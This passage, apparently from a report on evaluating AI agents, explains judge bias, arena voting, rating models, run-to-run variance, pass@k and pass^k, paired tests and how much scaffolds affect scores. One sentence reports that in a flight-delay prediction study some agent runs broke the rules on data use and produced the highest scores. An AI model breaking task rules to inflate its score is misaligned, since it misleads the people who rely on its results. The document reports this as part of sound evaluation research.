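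A judge's bias toward its own model family matters more for open-weight models, because all three GDPval-AA judges are closed models. Suppose the Claude judge picked Claude's work 10 percentage points too often. It would decide about a third of the matches between a Claude model and Moonshot's Kimi, so Claude's win rate in those matches would be 3.3 percentage points too high, which corresponds to about 23 rating points. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a rating of 1856, only 10 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, so a bias too small to notice in any single judgement could decide their order. The panel gives no protection against such bias on tasks with audio or video, because Gemini 3.8 Flash judges all of them.

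Some judges are also simply less accurate than others. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn that if a leaderboard treats all judges as equally reliable, more data can make it more confidently wrong. They add a reliability term for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate it together with the ratings. Version 2.1 of GDPval-AA uses a related method, Crowd-BT. In its standard form, a judge with quality *η* agrees with the true preference with probability *η* and reverses it otherwise, so

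*P(judge picks A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)*

If A is better 65 percent of the time and *η* is 0.9, the judge picks A only 62 percent of the time. An ordinary fit would turn that 62 percent into a lead of 85 points, whereas Crowd-BT gives 108. The method corrects for random mistakes, but it can't detect a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long reports, because those judges agree with each other.

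GLM-5.2's rating of 1524 in June also can't be compared with Kimi's 1856 in November, because version 2.1 drops the human baseline and fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Even within one version, the ratings have error bars, which are plus or minus 27 points for Kimi and 26 for Opus 5.5. If the two errors are independent, the 10-point lead could be anything from a lead of about 47 points to a deficit of about 27.

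A model's rating also depends on its reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1830 at its highest setting and 1753 at the next one down. The formula implies that the higher setting would win 61 percent of comparisons between the two. The ranking may compare an open-weight model listed at a single setting with the best of several entries for a closed model.

### Human votes: Code Arena

In Code Arena, people choose between web applications that agents have built. LMArena (now called Arena), the company behind Chatbot Arena, explains the process in *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*. A visitor requests an application, such as a text editor with a dark mode. Two agents each plan the work, create and edit files, and produce a working page. The visitor tries both pages without knowing which models made them, then votes for one. The company asks voters to consider whether the application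 works, is easy to use and matches the request, but a vote can also reflect taste in design.

A win therefore means that one visitor preferred one application after a short trial. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the relevant skill as the ability to make an appealing application that works as the user intended. Most visitors won't notice a security flaw or code that another programmer would struggle to maintain. But a real person asks for the application and uses it before choosing, which no judge in GDPval-AA does.

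A model's rating is less certain when it has fewer votes. On 24 February 2026, Arena's ranking for HTML applications had 123,082 votes on 46 models. The leading model had 419 votes and an error of plus or minus 33 points, while a model with 8,081 votes had an error of plus or minus 10. Two models from Z.ai were in ninth and tenth place, 4 points apart. The first had 4,991 votes and a plausible rank of 8th to 14th, while the second had 348 votes and a plausible rank of 5th to 19th. New models are usually the ones readers are most interested in, but their ratings are less certain because they have few votes.

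The site's visitors also choose the tasks, so the ranking reflects what they want, and a different setting can produce a different order. *Copilot Arena* (2025) offered programmers pairs of suggestions from 10 models inside their own code editor and collected more than 11,000 choices. It reports that its ranking differed from those of existing tests, and attributes the difference to more realistic tasks. Its models were completing code, not working as agents, but the same problem would affect a company whose programmers never build the kind of small web page that the site's visitors request.

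Voters have biases that resemble those of model judges. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two that the company found in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests partway through. Voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the fit. For position, the corrected formula has the form

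*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − b)/400))*

where *b* is the advantage of being on the left. If the left-hand answer won 52 percent of contests between equal models, *b* would be about 14 points, and the fit would subtract it. Arena applied these corrections to its rankings for text, images, search and documents. It didn't list Code Arena among them.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that uses the same approach to control for length, formatting and loading time. Making these corrections requires deciding what counts as quality. A user may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, and correcting for length then removes some of the answer's merit. Similarly, someone choosing an agent for live use may care a great deal about waiting time.

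Some Code Arena entries run in the site's own scaffold, while others run in their developer's. In July 2026, for example, Arena listed GPT-5.6 Sol both with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and without it. Only the entries in the site's scaffold allow a comparison of models alone. SWE-Model-Arena's *LLM4ASE Leaderboard* runs every model in one open-source scaffold, opencode, so all its entries can be compared this way. A sister project, SWE-Agent-Arena's *A4SE Leaderboard*, has people vote on complete command-line agents instead.

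Votes become less practical as tasks get longer, because few people will sit through two long sessions to compare them. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which doesn't use pairwise votes. It assigns each session a model at random and records signs of success or failure, including whether the user approved the result, whether praise outnumbered complaints, and whether the agent called tools that don't exist. A model's score is the average outcome in its own sessions minus the average across a fixed mix of models, usually in equal shares. Random assignment keeps a model from scoring well merely because people with easy tasks choose it. In one week, users gave the site's agents 160,480 tasks, far more than people would probably compare in pairs.

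The signals are hard to define well, and Arena has already had to change two of the original five. One measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Agents that made no mistakes got no credit, and agents that made many had more chances to earn it. The other measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, and it also ignored sessions without failures. After Arena revised this second signal in October 2026, many models moved in its ranking.

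Arena's *Product Changelog* describes another way to reduce the need for voters. Since July 2026, the company has also offered rankings from reward models, which have learned to predict human preferences from millions of past votes. Running these models is much cheaper than collecting votes, but they would copy any bias in the past votes.

### Games and contests

Agents can also play against each other in games with fixed rules, either by choosing every move themselves or by writing programs that play for them. The rules decide who wins, so a contest needs no judge, and agents gain no advantage from a long report or an attractive layout.

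A win means that an agent beat one opponent at one game, which may be very different from the user's task. An agent with a better strategy can still lose because it misread the required format for a move. That failure matters to someone who wants an agent that follows instructions, but not to someone interested in planning, so a good report counts such forfeits separately. The result can also depend as much on the choice of game as on the players. For instance, *Kimi K2.6 Just Beat the Frontier Labs at Their Own Game* reports that in a coding contest won by Kimi K2.6, its rivals fell behind on the larger grids, so the order might have been different if the contest had used only small grids.

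Organisers can remove much of the luck. If moving first is an advantage, as in chess, each pair plays twice and swaps sides. In a card game, they can deal the same cards again with the players swapped, so that each gets the good hand once. Every entrant should also play every other, since an agent that draws weak opponents will look strong. Jason Mars, one of the University of Michigan researchers, says that a model that beats a grandmaster isn't necessarily the best, and that finding out takes very many games.

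Contests between programs written by agents are especially easy to overinterpret. Two programs can play 10,000 games in an afternoon, which shows very precisely which program is better but not which agent is, because each agent wrote only one program. If agent A would write the better program in 60 percent of attempts, a single contest still has a 40 percent chance of ranking agent B first, however many games the programs play. Having each agent write several programs in separate runs addresses this problem.

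### When a single rating fails

The Bradley-Terry model ranks all agents on a single scale. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be favoured against C by an even larger margin. Real results can break this rule. Suppose a judge ranks three agents A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. A then beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The judge's ranking is consistent within each task, but the overall results form a cycle because the agents are good at different things.

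Model judges can also produce cycles on a single task. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that even GPT-4 did so often enough to undermine its preferences, and that earlier researchers had tried six sets of instructions with little improvement. A judge can contradict itself if it compares A with B on accuracy but B with C on layout.

Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. If all pairs play equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the three agents the same rating and predicts 50 percent for every pair, an error of 20 percentage points. Uneven schedules can produce larger errors. Suppose A plays B 100 times and wins 70, B plays C 100 times and wins 70, and C plays A only 10 times and wins 7. The best fit rates A 109 points above B and B 109 points above C. It predicts that A would beat C 78 percent of the time, although A lost seven of their ten matches. A leaderboard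 that mostly pairs agents with similar ratings, as GDPval-AA does after its first stage, always has an uneven schedule.

Some tests instead compare every model with one fixed opponent. This takes fewer matches but can't reveal cycles. A might beat the fixed opponent more often than B does and still lose to B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes having the models play each other in a tournament, an approach that had already worked for games with cycles. A tournament makes the ranking less dependent on one opponent, but no single list can represent a cycle. For someone choosing between two agents, the record of their direct matches is more useful than their ratings, but few leaderboards display it prominently.

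Ratings depend on the pool of opponents for the same reason. An agent that is unusually good against one family of models will rise if more models of that family enter, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Singh and colleagues simulated a related problem, in which a model is removed from a leaderboard while the tasks are changing. Their four imaginary models had different strengths on two kinds of task. Model B, for example, beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind and 20 percent on the second. The contests began mostly with the first kind and gradually moved to the second. Removing D halfway through changed the final ranking, because D missed the later contests, which were mostly on the tasks it was good at.

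The simulated models were probably far more specialised than real ones, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is. The problem probably affects open-weight models slightly more. Singh and colleagues found that about 88 percent of open-weight models on Chatbot Arena had stopped receiving regular matches by early 2025, compared with 80 percent of closed ones. In the extreme case, if old and new models share no opponents, or one group wins every match against the other, the fit has no unique finite solution and the two groups can't be rated on the same scale.

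### Choosing which versions to enter

A developer usually has several versions of a model before release. If it can test all of them on a leaderboard and publish only the best result, its rating may be too high. This was the central charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million Chatbot Arena contests. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models.

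Each version's measured rating is its true rating plus some luck. The highest of several measurements is likely to have had good luck, so on average it is above that version's true rating, even if all the versions are identical. The size of the effect is less clear, because the study's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but the description of the simulation itself gives about 50 points from 20.

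LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. In its simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points. The company's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that the effect shrinks as votes accumulate and that new votes keep arriving after release.

A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high. With only 400 votes each, it would be rated about 39 points too high. Choosing the luckiest version could therefore matter much more on a newer leaderboard with few votes per model, at least until more votes come in.

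Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the error bars overlapped. Chance would often produce a 17-point difference, which is also why entering twice helps. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance, and more votes wouldn't remove a real difference between the versions.

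LMArena defends such gains, saying that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues reply that the version Arena voters like most may not be the best in general. To test this, they trained three copies of a Cohere model with different amounts of data from the site. The copy trained without any beat a fixed opponent on 23.5 percent of a set of Arena-style prompts, while the copy that got 70 percent of its training examples from the site won on 49.9 percent. That copy did no better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LMArena objected that a model, rather than human voters, had judged the answers. The experiment still shows that a developer can train for this style of question without making the model more knowledgeable, though it doesn't show how many rating points that would be worth on the site.

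They also disagreed about access. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also said that open models made up 40.9 percent of its official statistics, not the 8.8 percent it attributed to the study. Much of that difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues put the share of data at 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for open-weight ones, or 38.6 percent together.

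Willison criticised the company's first reply because it didn't address the main complaint, that developers could try dozens of versions and leave the worse scores unpublished. In its longer response, the company promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to allow perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* limits the ranking to generally available models, which the company says has always been its rule. This stops developers from displaying the score of a model that nobody can use, but it doesn't reveal how many other versions they tried first. With an open-weight model, outsiders can at least download the published version and test it again on tasks the developer didn't choose.

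## How much of a gap between two agents is chance?

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice usually gets two different scores, so a gap of two or three points between two agents may be due to chance. Testers can estimate how often chance alone would produce such a gap, and how many runs or tasks they need to rule it out.

Much of the variation comes from how a language model produces text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one of the tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

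### Ten runs of the same agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on the 500 code repairs of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for use in coding agents; and Mistral's 123-billion-parameter Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, a minimal one they wrote and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and a recommended or usual setting. Ten runs of each of these 12 configurations over all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories.

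Across ten runs of the same configuration, the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, averaged 23.9 percent at its usual temperature, but its scores ranged from 21.4 to 26.4. Someone who ran it once, made a useless change to the scaffold and ran it again could have reported a five-point improvement. Across configurations, the standard deviation, which is how far a single score typically falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

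Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation. In all six combinations of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large as at the usual temperature. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in the minimal scaffold from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. The researchers ran two of the models on their own hardware and reached Devstral-2 through Mistral's service, so the variation isn't specific to either setup.

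These models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, but newer agents' results also vary between runs. Sediqin and colleagues compared five runs of each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task for several agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the agent, 27 to 42 percent of tasks had both passes and failures. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. But its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because luck on different tasks partly cancels out.

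### How small differences grow

Even at temperature 0, a model can produce different text from the same input. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that tiny change can decide which one the software picks. The model then continues from different text, so its later probabilities change too. An agent may also run a different command as a result and get back different information.

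Runs diverge very early in a trajectory that is usually thousands of tokens long. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, for DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

They traced one case in detail. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. In its reasoning, the model then wrote that it would "search for" the class in one run and "check" the source code in the other. The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and succeeded.

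Most early differences probably do no harm, because an easy task has many paths to a correct repair. They matter most on tasks near the limit of the agent's ability. In the GLM-5.1 test, 60.5 percent of the variation in the overall score came from whether the agent reached a verified final state, mostly on borderline tasks.

Removing the randomness doesn't reliably make an agent more consistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, at temperature 0 and with software that prevents other requests on the server from affecting the arithmetic. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18 percent for OpenCUA and from 15 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22 to 17 percent for a small Qwen model. At temperature 0, a model always takes the most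 probable token, which can commit the agent to a bad path as well as a good one.

### At least one success, or success every time

Pass@1 doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time, but *pass^k*, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, does. Its optimistic counterpart, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of them succeeds. With *n* runs at each of *N* tasks and *cᵢ* successes at task *i*, the standard estimates are

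*pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]*

*pass^k = (1/N) × Σ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]*

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. For *k* = 1, both formulas give the ordinary pass@1.

When an agent succeeds in 5 of 10 runs on a task, those runs form 45 possible pairs. Both runs failed in 10 of the pairs, so pass@2 is 35/45, or 0.78. Both succeeded in another 10, so pass^2 is 10/45, or 0.22. Squaring the success rate would give 0.25 for pass^2. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average because it counts a single run as if it were two separate attempts.

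DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent. With five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5 percent all five times (pass^5). If it had the same 34.4 percent chance on every task, pass@5 would have been 88 percent and pass^5 only 0.5 percent. Some tasks must therefore have been easy for the agent and many nearly impossible. Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5 percent, a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent. Five attempts would have mixed results on 37 percent of tasks for DeepSWE-preview and 27 percent for Devstral-2 (pass@5 minus pass^5).

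The difference can be large for stronger agents as well. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that a computer-use agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of OSWorld tasks in at least one of ten runs (pass@10) but about 36 percent in all ten (pass^10). Some of this inconsistency came from vague instructions, which an agent may satisfy only when it happens to guess what the grader requires. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state those requirements, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45 to 58 percent for GPT-5 and from 36 to 38 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

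The right measure depends on the job. A programmer with good tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 is relevant. An airline needs a high pass^k because it can't retry a customer's booking change and keep the best result.

The number of attempts allowed per task can also affect a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu compared Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B before and after further training on business tasks. The training raised pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, in all five areas they tested. In banking support, it rose from 48 to 62 percent. At pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions scored almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

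### Would the same tasks give the same order again?

Suppose a tester wants to know only which agent is better on the tasks in a benchmark. Run-to-run variation is then the only source of chance, and more runs reduce it. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of *σ*, the number of passes through the benchmark that each agent needs is

*n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²*

where *Δ* is the true gap. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The table applies the formula to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

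| True gap | Runs per agent if σ = 0.7 | If σ = 1.5 | If σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 points | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A comparison based on one run each is much weaker. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two identical agents would score at least 2 points apart about a third of the time. If one agent really were 2 points better, it would still score lower about one time in six. A tester with a single run per agent also can't estimate the standard deviation and has to use a value from someone else's experiment.

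The number of runs needed to confirm a gap varies greatly between benchmarks. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods for automatically improving agents and finds that the median improvement reported in nine earlier papers was 3.4 points. Confirming a gap of that size would take 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench but 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a gap of 1.2 points would take 181. These methods can produce a different agent on each run, which adds variation, so comparing two fixed agents should take fewer runs.

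A company that tests agents on a single task of its own cannot average out luck across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. They combined three scaffolds with two open-weight models and ran each of the six agents 52 times.

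The six agents' averages were within 0.0095 of each other, while the typical standard deviation of a single agent's runs was 0.0107. When two agents with the same model but different scaffolds were compared on the average of three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Confirming the widest gap between two such agents would take about 66 runs of each.

The same design could detect a larger effect. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091, seven times the standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate). But in comparisons of a single run from each model, the smaller model scored higher 28 percent of the time.

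A few runs may be too few to rank agents but still enough to get a good result. Taking the best of three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash raised the median score from 0.7385 to 0.7473, almost as high as the 0.7482 for one attempt with the larger GLM-5.3. But the user has to check the attempts before choosing one, because ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

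### Would new tasks of the same kind give the same order?

A buyer usually cares about tasks that aren't in the benchmark. The choice of tasks is therefore a second source of chance, even if every run gives the same result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If both models always repeat their answers, the second will always win on those questions, but it could easily lose on another 100.

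Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the total uncertainty in an agent's average score:

*variance = (τ² + q/n) / N*

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *n* is the number of runs per task, and *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task. *τ²* is the variance of *p* between tasks, and *q* is the average of *p(1 − p)*, which measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task shrinks only the *q/n* term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

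Suppose an agent's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and the benchmark has 66 tasks, like Terminal-Bench 4.0. The standard error of the agent's average score is 6.2 points with one run per task, 4.2 with five and still 3.6 with an unlimited number. If a tester can do 500 runs in total, one run at each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while ten runs at each of 50 tasks gives 4.5. Adding tasks therefore reduces the standard error more than repeating runs does, though someone has to write and check the new tasks.

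Treating repeated runs of a task as new tasks makes a result look far too certain. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

Wang says the original Terminal-Bench paper made a related mistake, because its error bars covered only the variation between runs. Those error bars are appropriate if only the specific tasks matter, as in a driving test with published questions. Some people also defend small benchmarks by arguing that nobody can solve hard tasks by guessing. Wang accepts that a single solution to a famous open problem would be convincing, but argues that once agents solve some of the tasks, the ordinary statistical rules apply.

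Suppose two agents score 31 and 33 percent in single runs of 500 tasks each. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second agent's lead then runs from about −4 to +8 points, so either agent could be better.

These calculations treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger population, but benchmark makers choose them, often from a few sources. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 projects, so an agent that knows one of them well may gain on many tasks at once. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives, and more runs can't correct for a poor choice of tasks.

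New data can also shrink a measured gain. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the data the agents had used to check their progress. On flights from 2007, the programs' improvement over the original was only a third as large. GLM-5.3's lead over its smaller version fell from 0.87 to 0.44 of a standard deviation.

### Comparing agents task by task

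Testing both agents on the same tasks and comparing their results on each one removes much of the uncertainty. If one student scores 50 percent on this year's exam and another scored 60 percent on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. Giving both students the same exam rules out that explanation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method, called a paired comparison, for language models.

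For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the tasks that both agents solved or both failed. If *b* is the number of tasks that only the first agent solved and *c* is the number that only the second solved, the tester calculates

*χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)*

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

On 500 tasks, scores of 31 and 33 percent mean 155 and 165 successes. Suppose the first agent alone solved 5 tasks and the second alone solved 15. Then *χ²* is 100/20, or 5, and the difference is significant. If those counts are 50 and 60 instead, *χ²* is 100/110, or 0.9, which chance could easily produce. The scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't run this test if a leaderboard publishes only totals.

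Real comparisons are usually closer to the second case. Wang found that a paired difference typically has about the same standard error as one agent's score. Here that is 2.1 points, compared with 3 for the unpaired comparison, so with one run each, the lead would have to be about 4 points to be significant.

Pairing doesn't help more because an agent's results vary from run to run. If an agent's score on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, and luck on each task is independent, two runs would give different results on about 110 tasks. The agents in the second example differ on as many tasks, so their results could have come from the same agent run twice.

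Averaging several runs at each task before pairing removes much of the variation between runs. Wang calculated that on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a gap between two models must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and between 2 and 4 when the paired results are averages. The reduction is largest for models that tend to fail the same tasks, such as two versions of one model, because the remaining difference between their scores depends less on which tasks are in the set.

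McNemar's test can also show whether an agent's consistency has changed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent passed it in all three runs. After they made cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 20 more tasks than it gained, a significant drop.

This all-or-nothing count misses smaller changes, such as an improvement from one success in three attempts to two. The researchers therefore also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks each task's change in successes by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses. With clearer instructions, Kimi K2.5 gained only 9 more fully reliable tasks than it lost, which wasn't significant, but its number of successes per task increased significantly by the Wilcoxon test.

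### When a ranking survives a rerun

Agents' scores can vary a good deal from run to run without changing their ranking much. Liu and colleagues ran eight agents three times on each of the 32 tasks in the first version of Accelerate Bench, which tests how well agents speed up programs. The table groups the results into three rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
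| Hy4-Preview | 34.6 | 32.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.9 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 26.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 25.4 | 22.2 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19.2 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.5 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Hy3 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 11.8 |

Hy4-Preview's score rose by more than 7 points between the second and third rounds, and GLM-5.2's fell by almost 6. Results on individual tasks varied even more. Yet the same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only two or three of the 28 possible pairs of the eight agents changed order between any two rounds. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was between 0.79 and 0.86.

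The ranking held because the agents' average scores ranged from 12 to 36, far more than the typical change between rounds. Where the averages were close, their order was mostly luck. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, came fifth, seventh and sixth in the three rounds. A buyer could safely conclude that Hy4-Preview did better than Hy3 on these tasks, but would have little basis for choosing between the two DeepSeek V4 models.

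Some of the variation comes from the grader. On the benchmark's next version, Liu and colleagues regraded the same finished programs without rerunning the agents. Regrading alone gave a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for new runs of GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Ten of the 173 programs switched between correct and incorrect. Most of those had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and many tasks test a program on new inputs each time.

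They also estimated how much the ranking of 16 agents on that version depends on the choice of tasks. They drew 32 tasks at random from the benchmark's 32, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap between each pair of agents. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval for each gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led every agent that didn't use a Claude model, and the lower ends of the intervals for those leads were all at least 13.4 points. Below the two Claude agents, the gap between any two neighbours in the ranking could be due to the choice of tasks, including the 2.4 points between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Of the 120 pairs, 64 had an interval that excluded zero. These intervals are still too narrow for someone choosing an agent, because they leave out the variation between runs, and a different scaffold or host can change a score even more.

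## How much of a score comes from the software and hosting around the model?

Changing the scaffold or host can move the same weights' score by several points, and occasionally by tens of points. If a change helps one model and hurts another, rather than helping all models equally, the ranking depends on a choice of scaffold or host that a leaderboard's readers may know nothing about.

### Ranking agents and ranking models

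Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,900 runs from 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs came from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers 13 scaffolds. On those nine, the results ranked complete agents (fixed pairs of model and scaffold) with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the underlying models with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84.

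Reliability here runs from 0 to 1. It is the squared correlation between the measured results and the results that testing on every task and scaffold of the same kind would give. Psychologists developed the method, generalizability theory, for tests of people, where a mark can depend on the examiner as well as on the person. For a benchmark with *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

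*reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))*

Each capital letter or pair of letters is a variance, a measure of how widely something differs.

- *M* is the variance between models in average ability, which is what the tester wants to measure.
- *MT* is the variation that arises because different tasks suit different models. One model may be good with databases and another with web pages. More tasks average this out.
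- *MS* is the variation that arises because different scaffolds suit different models. Only more scaffolds reduce it.
- *R* is everything left over, including the luck of a single run. More tasks and more scaffolds both reduce it.

The formula has no term for a scaffold's overall quality, because a better scaffold raises every model's score without changing their ranking.

The table applies the formula to invented variances of 1 for *M*, 1 for *MT* and 0.5 for *MS*. *R* is 3.29, which follows from the statistical model Hardy and colleagues used.

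| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |

With one scaffold, even an unlimited number of tasks raises reliability only from 0.63 to 0.67. Splitting the original 50 runs between two scaffolds instead raises it to 0.74.

When the tester wants to rank complete agents, how well the model and scaffold match (*MS*) counts as part of the difference between agents and no longer as error, since the buyer gets both. If the scaffolds also differ in average quality (variance 0.5) and in which tasks suit them (variance 1), the reliability for agents on 50 tasks is 0.95.

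Real benchmarks show a similar pattern. Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, has 300 tasks, yet its reliability for ranking models was 0.148, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.153. More tasks would add at most about 0.10 to reliability on any of the nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely model rankings agree between two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

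These estimates are rough because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. For example, the 95 percent interval for Online-Mind2Web's agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577. With so few scaffolds, a general mismatch between models and scaffolds is hard to distinguish from a fault in one scaffold.

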